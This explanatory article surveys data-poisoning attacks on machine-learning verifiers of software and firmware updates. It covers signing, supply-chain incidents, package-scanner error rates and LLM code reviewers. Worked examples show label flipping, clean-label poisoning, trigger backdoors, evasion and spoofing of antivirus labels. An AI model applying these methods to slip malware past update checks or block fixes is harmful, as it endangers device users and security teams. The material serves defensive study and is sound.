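# Training-data poisoning of machine-learning classifiers that verify software and firmware updates

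## How software updates are checked and what data poisoning means

A software update changes the programs on a device after it has left the factory. Firmware is the software that controls hardware at a low level, such as a car's brakes or a factory's pumps, and a bad firmware update can stop or endanger the machine it runs. Vendors therefore protect the update pipeline, the steps of building, signing, distributing, checking and installing an update. Their main protection is the code signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Some pipelines add a learned verifier, a trained classifier or anomaly detector whose output helps determine whether an update is accepted.

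A machine-learning verifier learns its rules from training examples. In a data poisoning attack, an adversary adds or alters examples so that the trained model makes the errors the adversary wants. A poisoned verifier may pass one malicious update and still handle ordinary updates correctly, which makes the fault hard to notice.

### From build to rollback

An electronic control unit (ECU) is one of the small computers that run a car's engine, brakes or locks. *Cybersecurity of Firmware Updates* (Bielawski, Gaynier and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US road-safety regulator, divides an ECU firmware update into packaging, transport, reception and installation, with an optional stage of later checks. Updates to industrial controllers go through much the same stages, which *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) describes for SUIT, an Internet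 standard for updating small connected devices.

The vendor first compiles its own code and its suppliers' components into a binary image. The update package contains either the whole image or only the differences from the previous version. Whole images were by far more common in the car industry when Bielawski and colleagues wrote.

The next step is signing. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues threats to embedded devices, recommends that the vendor sign the entire firmware file with a private key that it protects, while the device holds the matching public key. Under SUIT, the author signs a manifest, a small metadata file that the device uses to determine whether the update applies to it, where to find the image, and how to check and install it.

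A firmware server distributes the result. A tracking server can push the update to devices, or each device can check for it at intervals. For a car, a courier may also bring the update to a service technician on a disc or memory stick. This is still common for the most important parts. In November 2026, Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* reported a claim by the eSync Alliance, an industry body, that many brake, steering and driver-assistance controllers get new software only at a service, or never.

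When the device receives the manifest, it checks the signature against a key it already holds and confirms that the update fits its model. It then fetches the image and checks that too. The bootloader, a small program that starts the device and can rewrite its memory, installs the update. Many ECUs have room for only one image, so the bootloader must erase the old firmware before it writes the new. If the power fails in between, the unit may not work until someone repeats the update, and in the worst case a workshop has to replace it. A unit with twice the memory can keep the old image and return to it immediately if the new one fails.

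That return is a helpful use of rollback. Attackers use rollback too, because old versions still carry valid signatures. An attacker can send a device a genuine old update with a security hole that the vendor has since fixed. Devices can block most such attempts by accepting only updates with a higher version number than the one installed. Tacchella and colleagues point out that a device that has been offline for a long time may be running an even older version, so it will still accept the outdated update as newer. They propose that the device tell the server which version it has just installed.

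A learned verifier could check an update at the vendor before it is signed, on the distribution server, or at a gateway in the vehicle or plant.

### What a code signature proves

A valid signature indicates that the file came from someone who controls the signing key (origin) and that nobody has altered it since it was signed (integrity). Both conclusions hold even if the file passed through a hostile server, which is the situation SUIT was designed for.

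Neither conclusion concerns what the code does. Tacchella and colleagues write that the SUIT process gives "no guarantees on the effective content" of an update. An author can unknowingly sign a vulnerable component, or sign an image whose source code someone has altered to include malicious code, as in the attempt to plant a backdoor in the compression library xz. Bielawski and colleagues, who rank malware installation as the biggest risk of update mechanisms, list several ways it can happen without breaking the signature scheme. These include a real authority signing unauthorised software, a compromised supplier and stolen signing credentials.

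The two conclusions hold only if the device checks the signature correctly. MITRE's *TID-213*, an entry in its threat catalogue, collects cases where devices did not. One flaw in Cisco's network software let a person with physical access boot an unsigned image. The key also has to belong to the party whose name is on it. In 2026 an intruder tricked support staff at DigiCert, a company that issues signing certificates, and retrieved genuine certificates on other customers' approved orders. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the intruder, and criminals had used some of them to sign password-stealing malware. Such certificate theft matters mostly for desktop software. A controller that trusts only its vendor's own key doesn't need an outside issuer, but the vendor still has to keep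 the key safe, and the signing keys of Nvidia, Samsung and MSI have all leaked in recent years.

Update frameworks differ in how far they limit the damage from a stolen key. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification, splits signing authority among several roles with separate keys and can require signatures from more than one key. It also stores offline the keys that can replace all others. A thief who steals one online key therefore gains little, and the vendor can revoke that key. Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles and adds a director repository, through which the carmaker controls which image goes to which ECU. An ECU that performs the full check installs an image only if the director and a separate image repository agree on it. SUIT is weaker because, according to Tacchella and colleagues, it offers no protection against an attacker who holds the firmware author's signing key. They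 also note that TUF does not cover attacks in which the adversary tampers with an update's dependencies without stealing a key.

To address the content problem, they propose that each update carry a list of its software components and a set of formal proofs. The device would compare the list with a database of known vulnerabilities. The proofs would show that the code has certain properties, such as keeping the old execution paths intact. A second party would sign the proofs with a different key, so an attacker would have to compromise two processes. But a proof covers only the property someone thought to state. A learned verifier can catch a wider range of problems, but with less certainty, because it estimates from past examples whether a file as a whole looks malicious.

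### A signed release that carried malware

DAEMON Tools is a Windows program for mounting disk images. In early May 2026 the security company Kaspersky (2026) found that installers on the program's official website had contained malicious code since 8 April. The installers and the three altered program files inside them carried the developer's own digital signature. Whenever Windows started one of the altered files, hidden code contacted a server at a look-alike web address and waited for commands.

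Kaspersky counted several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. Most victims received only a tool that collected information about their machine. About a dozen machines, in government, science, manufacturing and retail, also received a remote-control program. Kaspersky concludes that the attackers used the first tool to choose targets for the second. The developer confirmed on the DAEMON Tools blog that someone had interfered with its infrastructure and that packages were already compromised in its build environment. The developer released a clean version on 5 May, within twelve hours of hearing of the problem.

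Someone tampered with the files before they were signed with the developer's key and released, so a signature check could not have detected the change. A content check would have had to detect an addition to the start-up code of three files in an otherwise working product, and nobody found that addition for about a month.

These were installers that people downloaded, not firmware that devices fetched automatically. An attack on cPGuard, a security suite for web servers, shows what can happen when updates are delivered automatically. Zorz (2026) reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that an attacker who had obtained the key to the vendor's update storage uploaded fake versions in five minutes on 2 November 2026. Over roughly the next 70 minutes, about 2,950 customer servers installed the fake update and ran it with full administrator rights. The update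 collected password hashes and access keys and left a hidden way back in.

Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* describes a case in vehicles, in which attackers used the legitimate update app on DoFun head units (the screens and computers that run a car's entertainment system) to install malware. Kaspersky (2026) called this the first documented infection through a chain built for car head units, and said one of its aims was advertising fraud. The report describes no attack on brakes or steering.

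### Training, scores and errors in a small example

Suppose a vendor wants a learned verifier and has 20 past files to train it on. Ten are legitimate updates and ten are malicious. That verdict, attached to each file, is its label. Suppose also that an analysis tool reduces each file to a single measurement from 0 to 100, which tends to be higher for malicious code. (The numbers are invented, and real verifiers use many measurements.)

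Training means fitting a rule to the labelled files. In this example the rule needs only two averages: 20 for the files with the label "legitimate" and 60 for those with the label "malicious". For a new file with measurement *x*, the classifier computes a score:

score = (*x* − legitimate average) / (malicious average − legitimate average)

A file at the legitimate average scores 0 and a file at the malicious average scores 1. The vendor picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the pipeline rejects every file that scores at or above it. If the legitimate average is 20 and the malicious average is 60, a new malicious update that measures 42 gets a score of (42 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.55, and the pipeline blocks it.

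A verifier can let a malicious update through (false acceptance) or block a legitimate one (false rejection). For example, it might reject an unusual but legitimate update that measures 45 and scores 0.63. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let that update through, but it would also admit the malicious one at 42. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both are serious in a safety-critical device, where even a rejected update may be the fix for a known vulnerability.

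### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Suppose an adversary slips two more files into the training set before the vendor trains the model. Both are malicious and measure 60, but they are labeled "legitimate". The legitimate average becomes (10 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 12, or about 26.7, while the malicious average stays at 60. One verdict changes, even though the formula and the threshold are the same.

| New file | Measurement | Score, clean training | Score, poisoned training | Verdict |
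| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate, typical | 30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | accepted both times |
| Malicious, mild | 42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | rejected, then accepted |
| Legitimate, unusual | 45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | rejected both times |
| Malicious, blatant | 55 | 0.88 | 0.85 | rejected both times |

The poison rate, the share of the training set that the adversary planted or altered, is 2 in 22, or about 9%. The measurement at which the model switches between acceptance and rejection has moved from 40 to about 43.3. The vendor would probably test the new model on ordinary files and compute its clean accuracy, the share it classifies correctly. Clean accuracy does not change unless a test file falls between 40 and 43.3.

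This variant is label flipping, since the planted files carry wrong labels. Mislabeling can also happen without an attack on the training set. A vendor that had collected the official DAEMON Tools releases in April 2026 and labeled them legitimate would have stored mislabeled malware for weeks. Nobody has reported this happening, but the example shows why a valid signature is a weak basis for a label.

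Correct labels don't rule out poisoning either. If the two planted files were harmless programs that measure 60, "legitimate" would be the right label for both, but the average would move by the same amount and the classifier would still accept the update at 42. This is called clean-label poisoning, and a reviewer who rechecked every label would find nothing wrong.

An adversary can also lower the border by using training files that have low measurements and the label "malicious", so that the verifier begins to reject legitimate updates. Tacchella and colleagues list blocking updates as one goal of attackers on update systems, because a device that cannot install a fix remains vulnerable.

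In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the malicious update and leaves training alone. The adversary reworks the file until it measures 38, and the unpoisoned model scores it at 0.45 and accepts it. The vendor can respond by training the model further on the file that got through. Poisoning also makes the training set suspect, so a model retrained on the same data will have the same fault.

A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning: a learned rule that changes the model's verdict only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The one-number classifier is too simple to hold such a rule, so give it a second input that records whether a file contains some particular harmless pattern. If nearly all the training files with that pattern carry the label "legitimate", a flexible model can learn to accept any file that has it. A blatantly malicious update at 60 then passes with the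 trigger and fails without it. (In malware analysis the same word means a hidden program for remote access, and Kaspersky uses it in that sense for the code in DAEMON Tools.)

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, usually the share of trigger-carrying malicious samples that the poisoned model accepts. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test files, may still be perfect because those files do not contain the trigger. A vendor who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious reason to test for it.

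### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a learned verifier in a safety-critical update pipeline. The incidents above show that malicious code does travel through trusted channels, which is a reason to inspect signed content, but none of them involved a poisoned model. The evidence on poisoning is indirect. Most of it comes from malware classifiers, which sort Windows programs or Android apps into harmful and harmless, and some work on defences reports results only for image classifiers.

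Malware classifiers are fairly similar to update verifiers, since both judge executable files and both face an adversary who wants a harmful file to pass. But their training sets may differ a great deal. Malware classifiers typically learn from large collections with many contributors and many examples of both harmless and malicious files, while the maker of a brake controller may issue a few releases a year and never have seen a malicious one. With so few samples, each planted file would have more influence, as the two files in the example did, but an outsider would also find it harder to plant one. It is therefore reasonable to expect the mechanisms to carry over to update verifiers, though the poison rates and success rates from malware experiments may not.

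## How a classifier judges an update

Most published error rates for classifiers that verify updates come from scanners for package registries, the public collections from which programmers install other people's code. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Like an update verifier, a registry scanner judges new software releases, but these releases are mostly readable source code, and almost anyone can publish one.

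### From file to verdict

Each measurement the classifier uses is called a feature. Some features are static properties, such as the size of a file or how random its text looks. Others describe the code, usually by counting calls to functions that reach the network, the disk or the operating system. Metadata features cover the name, the author and the version history. An analyst gets behavioural features by installing the software on an isolated machine and recording what it does.

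All of these features have blind spots. A publisher can invent metadata. Code features miss instructions that a program downloads or unscrambles only while it runs, and behavioural features miss whatever happens after the recording stops. In *DySec*, Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of features matters. They collected 14,271 Python packages, half of them malicious, installed each one on a cluster of isolated Raspberry Pi computers and recorded its activity for 120 seconds. They trained one model on this behaviour. For comparison, they rebuilt two earlier methods, one using metadata and one using code and file properties, and tested all three on 2,141 packages held back from training.

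| Features | Legitimate packages flagged | Malicious packages missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Code and file properties | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Behaviour during installation | 3.2% | 4.9% |

These percentages are calculated from the counts of right and wrong verdicts. Mehedi and colleagues report lower error rates for behaviour, 1.6% and 2.4%, because they divide by all test packages, although each kind of error was possible in only half of them. Classifying by behaviour caught somewhat more malware than classifying by code. Behaviour would probably be harder to collect for firmware, since a controller's image runs only on that controller or an emulator.

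The features go into a model. Registry scanners often use decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests such as whether a package calls more than three network functions. A random forest trains about a hundred trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. If 63 of 100 trees vote "malicious", the score is 0.63. XGBoost, another popular method, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

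If the score reaches the threshold, the pipeline can block the release or hold it until a person has reviewed it. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, described a package scanner that uses both options. A language model weighs more than 30 indicators from static scans, then either marks the package as malware or passes it to a human researcher. In a device update pipeline, the effect of a wrong rejection also depends on where the check runs. An engineer loses some time if the vendor's verifier wrongly rejects an update before signing, whereas a wrong rejection by a verifier in the vehicle leaves the vehicle without the fix until someone intervenes.

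### Binaries, packages and changes between releases

Firmware reaches a device as a binary, a compiled program without its source code. A malware classifier for binaries works from the raw bytes, the layout of the file, the external functions it uses, or the output of a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from the binary. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, note that this reconstruction is inexact and that embedded firmware is harder to check because it often combines several projects in one block.

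A registry scanner usually has the source code, but like most binary classifiers it judges each release on its own, which can be misleading. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two Python packages that both encode data and make web requests. One processes images and the other steals system information. Three rule-based scanners flagged the harmless one as malicious.

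A detector that compares a release with its predecessor has more context than one that examines the release alone. For example, if a brake controller's firmware has never opened a network connection, a new version has no obvious reason to open one. Comparing releases is also well suited to detecting attacks like the one on DAEMON Tools, where malicious code arrived in new releases of a trusted product. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues describe the same danger for npm in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*.

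The crudest check measures how similar the old and new files are and rejects an update that differs too much. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test of this check on updates to tools for AI agents. A lenient limit let through all 40 legitimate updates, but also two of the three malicious ones. A limit strict enough to block all three also blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate updates, including every one that added a function. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide, and it makes more sense to look at what changed. Froh, Gobbi and Kinder (2023), in *Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages*, did this for npm packages using program analysis instead of a trained model, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

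Udeshi and colleagues propose a method for binaries. A tool lists the functions that the new version adds, removes or modifies. A language model summarises each one and rates it as none, low, medium or high in five categories: sensitive behaviour (B), sensitive resources (R), and possible harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The ratings correspond to numbers between 0 and 0.6, which combine into a score from 0 to 10:

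S = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − R)

M = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

score = 5.3 S + 6.1 M, or 0 if M = 0

For a function that reads stored passwords and sends them over the network, B and R might both be high (0.6 each), which makes S 0.84. If C is also high (0.56) and the other two harms are absent, M is 0.56 and the score rounds up to 7.9. The language model then examines the five or ten highest-scoring functions to judge whether the changes fit the program's stated purpose.

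Udeshi and colleagues took 98 pairs of consecutive versions of six open-source programs and injected three kinds of malware into the newer version of each pair. This gave 98 clean comparisons and 294 malicious ones. The best set-up caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. But three quarters of the test updates were malicious, so most alarms could easily be correct. The figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, or roughly 4%.

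Any such comparison assumes that the earlier release was clean, and an adversary who is patient enough can attack that assumption.

### Tests on Python packages

In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a scanner that maps which functions in a package call which, and measures how central the sensitive ones are. A harmless package may start another program once, at the edge of the map, while in a malicious package that call tends to be near the centre. They combined 9,664 known malicious packages with 10,000 popular ones, trained the scanner on a random 80% and tested it on the rest. It caught 98.4% of the malicious packages, and 99.6% of its alarms were correct.

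Splitting a collection of packages at random into training and test sets probably makes the classifier's task too easy, because near-copies of the same package end up in both sets. Attackers publish malicious packages in batches, and Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 packages.

Gao and colleagues also ran MalGuard on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks from December 2024. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and six were pranks. Nobody checked the remaining packages, so the number of malicious packages that MalGuard missed is unknown.

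In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) also estimated how much malware a classifier misses. They trained an XGBoost model on a 2023 collection of about 6,500 packages and chose a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate ones. On held-out packages from the same collection, the model caught about 95% of the malware. They then collected 122,398 releases from PyPI between October and December 2024 and labelled them using public databases of malicious packages and their own review of the releases that detectors flagged. On these releases, detection fell to 69%. The real figure may be lower, because malware that neither the databases nor the detectors found doesn't count as a miss.

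DySec held up better on newer software. Mehedi and colleagues tested it on 500 popular packages and 500 recently disclosed malicious ones that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the popular packages and missed 3.8% of the malicious ones. Some of the test labels were also doubtful, because six of the supposedly harmless packages behaved suspiciously. PyPI's maintainers removed four of them and defended the other two, one of which is a legitimate tool for relaying network traffic.

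### When malicious updates are rare

In most of these tests, about half the files are malicious. In a real update pipeline, hardly any are, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 10,000 updates arrive and 5 of them are malicious. A verifier that detects 95% of malicious updates and raises false alarms on 0.1% of legitimate ones will produce

- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alarms, and
- 9,995 × 0.001 = about 10 false alarms.

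With about 5 true alarms and 10 false ones, an alarm is correct only a third of the time, even though both error rates are very low. At this scale, DySec's 3.2% false-alarm rate on its main test would produce about 320 false alarms. In *Towards Classifying Benign and Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call the false-alarm rate of their npm classifier "nearly 0%" in the abstract, but their results show a rate of 2% to 3%, with about 18% of malicious packages missed. A 2% rate would produce 200 false alarms here.

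Montaruli and colleagues show how much detection a stricter threshold costs. They used 37 days of PyPI releases from spring 2025, 91,949 in all, of which 216 were known to be malicious. Their final model gave these results:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
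| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |

The 0.1% setting was chosen for PyPI because its maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review flagged packages. PyPI tried malware scanning in 2020 but gave it up two years later because it produced too many false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, maintainers would review only about two false alarms a day, but the scanner misses more than half of the malware.

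Accuracy hides this almost completely. At the 0.1% setting the model's accuracy was 99.78%. A rule that accepted every release would have scored 99.76%.

For a device maker with 20 updates a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in 50 years. Even at 3%, it would see one every year or two, so it could use a much more sensitive threshold than PyPI. Montaruli and colleagues found a similarly manageable number of false alarms when they monitored the 584 Python packages that a large software company used in some of its products. At the 10% setting, the scanner raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, which one engineer could review in minutes a day. No attack happened in that period, so the trial could not measure a detection rate. A device maker would lack attacks to measure against for much longer, and would have to rely on error rates from other people's software.

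### Language models as reviewers

A large language model can judge a code change without any training on the operator's own files. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, published by the monitoring-software company Datadog, describes such a system for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. The system extracts the changed lines and adds details such as the author and the type of project. A language model then judges the intent of the change, and the system alerts a security engineer if the verdict is malicious.

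Datadog reports over 99.3% accuracy on hundreds of pull requests, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. It also reports a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%, which is the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless changes. If almost every harmless change passed, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means the classifier caught about 87% of the malicious ones. A few hundred cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000. Datadog produced these figures itself, on a test set it curated.

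PyGuard, the scanner by Guo and colleagues, combines a language model with a library of behaviour patterns drawn from known malware and from packages that older scanners had misjudged. On the researchers' own balanced collection, it reached 99.5% accuracy and raised two false alarms, while existing tools raised about 2,000. It also found 219 malicious packages on PyPI that nobody had reported.

A language model may not be worth the cost where a good feature set exists. Gao and colleagues gave 600 packages to GPT-3.5, an older model, and it caught 99.3% of the malicious ones. A random forest with hand-picked features caught 98%. For binaries, the choice of model made a large difference. Udeshi and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the injected malware, while the smaller GPT-5 nano caught 29% in the same set-up. Both are small 2025 models, and stronger ones may well do better.

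A ready-made language model has one clear advantage against poisoning because it isn't trained on the operator's own files, but the operator's data can still affect the verdict. Datadog attributes its low false-alarm rate partly to tuning its dataset and to rules that suppress alerts for patterns it considers safe. PyGuard looks up patterns that came from labelled packages. An adversary who could influence those rules or labels might achieve much the same result as poisoning a training set, though none of these works tests that.

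### Deployed and proposed verifiers

Datadog uses its reviewer in its own security work. In a 2026 follow-up, Datadog says the reviewer has identified both real attacks and authorised penetration tests, and describes extending it from pull requests to whole packages and registries. The pipeline in the BSides Las Vegas talk was also in use, and found over 600 malicious packages in March 2025, on average five minutes after publication.

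Other deployed checks may involve no trained model. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) describes a feature that compares a project's dependencies with a list of known malicious packages. This lookup can't recognise malware that nobody has reported. npm is moving an existing malware scan from after publication to before it, according to OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning*. It isn't clear whether that scanner uses machine learning. The change makes the scan more like an update verifier, because its verdict determines whether users receive the release.

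MalGuard, DySec and the detector by Montaruli and colleagues are research systems. Their developers ran them on real PyPI packages and reported what they found. PyPI removed many of the reported packages but did not adopt the scanners.

None of these works describes a learned verifier in the update pipeline of a vehicle, a medical device or an industrial controller. Udeshi and colleagues come closest, since embedded firmware is part of their motivation, but their system is a proposal tested on ordinary Linux programs. A manufacturer could be using such a verifier without having announced it. For safety-critical devices, the learned verifier is therefore best treated as a plausible design with no published error rates.

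### Why the models need retraining

A trained model reflects the software that existed when its training set was collected. To measure how quickly such models go out of date, Gao and colleagues trained several ordinary models, with hand-picked features, on packages from 2021 and 2022. An XGBoost model caught 80.3% of malicious packages from those same years, 59.0% of those from 2023 and 53.4% of those from 2024. A random forest's detection rate fell about as much, and its false-alarm rate rose from roughly 2% of legitimate packages to roughly 20% (calculated from the published precision and recall). The XGBoost model's false-alarm rate hardly changed.

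This is partly because attackers change their methods. An earlier study found the malicious code in the installation script of 69% of malicious PyPI packages. Among the malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues caught in 2025, the share was 38%. Attackers can also adapt to the detector. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, the detection rate of their XGBoost model fell from 95% to 24%. Adding some rewritten packages to the training set raised the rate to 87%, at least against the same kinds of rewriting.

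Training on newer data also helps a classifier handle ordinary change. After Montaruli and colleagues added their 2024 PyPI releases to the training set, detection on the 2025 releases rose from 70.8% to 83.3% at the 1% setting. Retraining is also fast. Gao and colleagues tested tree-based models that train in seconds, and they suggest that MalGuard could take in new packages every day.

A verifier for a single product line might lose accuracy more slowly than one for a whole registry, because one maker's code changes less. But a new compiler, chip or supplier library could alter many features at once, and a verifier that wasn't trained on such changes might reject a legitimate update. The maker would then have to retrain it. Each retraining brings in new files and labels, often from outside the company, which gives an adversary who had no access to the original training set a chance to poison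 the model.

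## Where training samples and labels come from, and how labels are corrupted

Retraining a verifier requires a regular supply of labelled files. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that collecting and labelling data in a controlled setting takes more time and money than many organisations have. Developers of security systems therefore download labelled files from outside services. Anyone who can supply a file or affect its label has some influence over what the model learns.

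### From the source to the training set

VirusTotal is a website that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines and stores each file with the verdicts. Anyone can submit a file, and many subscribers build training sets from the files and verdicts they download, so an outsider can get a sample into other people's training data without breaking into their systems. Package registries are almost as open to submissions. App stores and moderated software collections check what they accept, so researchers often take harmless samples from them.

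A firmware maker would probably rely more on private sources. The experiments on corrupted antivirus labels concern public platforms, so it is a matter of inference who could tamper with private ones:

- **Suppliers.** A supplier's developers and build servers determine what it delivers, and so does anyone who has broken into them. The maker will usually treat a delivery as legitimate.
- **Devices in the field.** These may report which firmware they run and how it behaves. Someone who owns or has taken over a device can falsify its reports.
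- **The internal archive of past releases.** Outsiders can't write to it directly, but employees, administrators and automated build systems can.

The next step is labelling. Labels may come from antivirus verdicts, an analyst, an earlier version of the verifier, or a blanket rule such as "everything we signed is legitimate". Each method gives a different party control over the labels. Under the blanket rule, for example, anyone who can get a file signed can also get it labelled legitimate.

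A program then converts the files into features and stores them with their labels. Engineers who maintain this store can change any entry. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only authorised and trusted users be allowed to modify training data. Signed data records can expose a later change to a label, but they can't show that the original label was correct. If the maker pays another company to train the model, that company can also alter the model.

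### What an adversary knows, controls and wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes poisoning attacks by the adversary's goal, knowledge and ability to manipulate data. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the training data, the model and its internal parameters. Assuming this much knowledge is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. In a black-box attack, the adversary lacks this knowledge, so they usually train a similar model on similar data and design the poison to work on that substitute.

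*Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) also distinguishes an adversary who can only add new samples from one who can modify existing samples and labels. The table applies these ideas to an update pipeline. Its entries are inferences, because nobody seems to have studied such adversaries in a real pipeline.

| Adversary | Likely knowledge | Samples and labels they can influence | What they could want |
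| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider who submits files to a public platform | How antivirus engines react to a file, but little about the model | Can add samples, and can influence labels only through the engines' verdicts | False rejection of a chosen product, or false acceptance of chosen malware |
| Supplier, or an intruder in its build system | The supplier's own code and perhaps the checks it must pass | Can add samples that the maker will probably label legitimate | False acceptance of later files that resemble them |
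| Person who controls devices in the field | What those devices record and send | Can falsify reports from those devices, and any labels based on them | False acceptance or false rejection, if the maker trains on such reports |
| Insider or intruder with access to the training store | Possibly the data, the features and the model | Can change any sample or label | False acceptance, false rejection or a general loss of accuracy |

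A general loss of accuracy is the easiest of these effects to notice, because ordinary tests measure it. It would suit a saboteur who wants the maker to stop trusting the verifier and switch it off. An attacker who wants one malicious update accepted has good reason to leave the model's other verdicts unchanged.

### Labels from antivirus verdicts

VirusTotal reports what each engine found but doesn't label a file malicious or legitimate. As *Maat* (2020) explains, researchers usually count the engines that flag a file and label it malicious if the count reaches a threshold. There is no standard threshold. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual one at about 10 engines, while a file generally counts as legitimate only if very few or no engines flag it. Researchers would then label a file malicious if 14 engines flagged it and legitimate if none did. A file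 flagged by four would be doubtful, and a careful researcher might leave it out.

This pooling usually prevents outsiders who submit a file from choosing its label directly. Dozens of companies' products determine the verdict, so a wrong label requires many of them to make the same mistake. Such mistakes may also be corrected later. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) notes that VirusTotal keeps updating its engines and retests stored files.

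But the same updates make labels unstable. *Maat* points out that a fixed threshold becomes unreliable when the set of engines changes. Some engines are also more accurate than others. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes attempts to replace simple counting with trained models that combine the verdicts. Such a model can give less weight to a poor engine, but training it requires trustworthy labels.

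The counting rule protects much better against malware being labelled legitimate than against harmless files being labelled malicious. An adversary can get a harmless file labelled malicious by misleading perhaps 10 engines out of 70, but to get malware labelled legitimate, they have to mislead almost every engine that would have detected it. Mislabelling malware this way is harder still when researchers take only their malicious samples from VirusTotal and their harmless ones from app stores, because malware that fools the engines on VirusTotal would then never enter the "legitimate" half of the training set.

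### Spoofed labels for Android apps

Many antivirus engines look for byte patterns or whole files found in earlier malware. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) used this to get harmless Android apps labelled as malware, which they call label spoofing. They placed a tiny file that engines already detect as malicious inside each app. The file did no harm there, and common feature extractors don't read that part of the app. The engines therefore reported malware, while a classifier trained on the app would get a harmless program's features with the label "malicious".

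To test the labels, Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 spoofed apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged by at least one engine, and by 13 of 62 on average. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file. No engine flagged any of these, so the inserted file caused the detections. The average spoofed app would be labelled malicious at a threshold of 10 detections but not at 20. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

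To avoid contaminating public data, they simulated the next step, training on spoofed apps. Their training set had about 32,900 apps, half of them malicious, and they changed the labels of some harmless apps to "malicious". They tested three feature extractors: Drebin, which records properties such as permissions and function calls; MaMaDroid, which records the order of calls; and MalScan, which maps the calls between functions. The table shows the percentage of malware detected when the threshold allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps.

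| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Lan and colleagues' results don't really support the claim in their abstract that poisoning 1% of samples is enough for a denial of service. At that rate, four of the five models lost only one to four percentage points. The neural network lost about 12, but its results varied by a similar amount between runs even without poison. At 5% and above, the damage to the neural network and the linear model is clear.

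The attack on a single app needed far less poison. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding five slightly different versions of it to the training set, all labelled malicious, for a poison rate of 0.015%. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, four of the five models then classified the genuine TikTok app as malware in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Detection of real malware hardly changed.

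Allowing only 0.1% false alarms made the attack much harder against some models. The linear model never rejected TikTok, even with 1,000 planted versions, and the boosted trees rejected it only with more than five. Five were still enough to make the MaMaDroid model reject it in 90% of runs and the MalScan model in 80%. The planted versions were altered lists of features, not working apps that had gone through VirusTotal. The experiments therefore demonstrate false labels and their effect on training separately, but not the whole attack from submission to a poisoned model.

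### False labels in both directions

Yang and colleagues extended the idea to Windows programs, with a method that works even if the classifier ignores no part of the file. Antivirus engines often react to a short pattern of bytes, while a trained classifier summarises much larger parts of the file. A small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the classifier's features.

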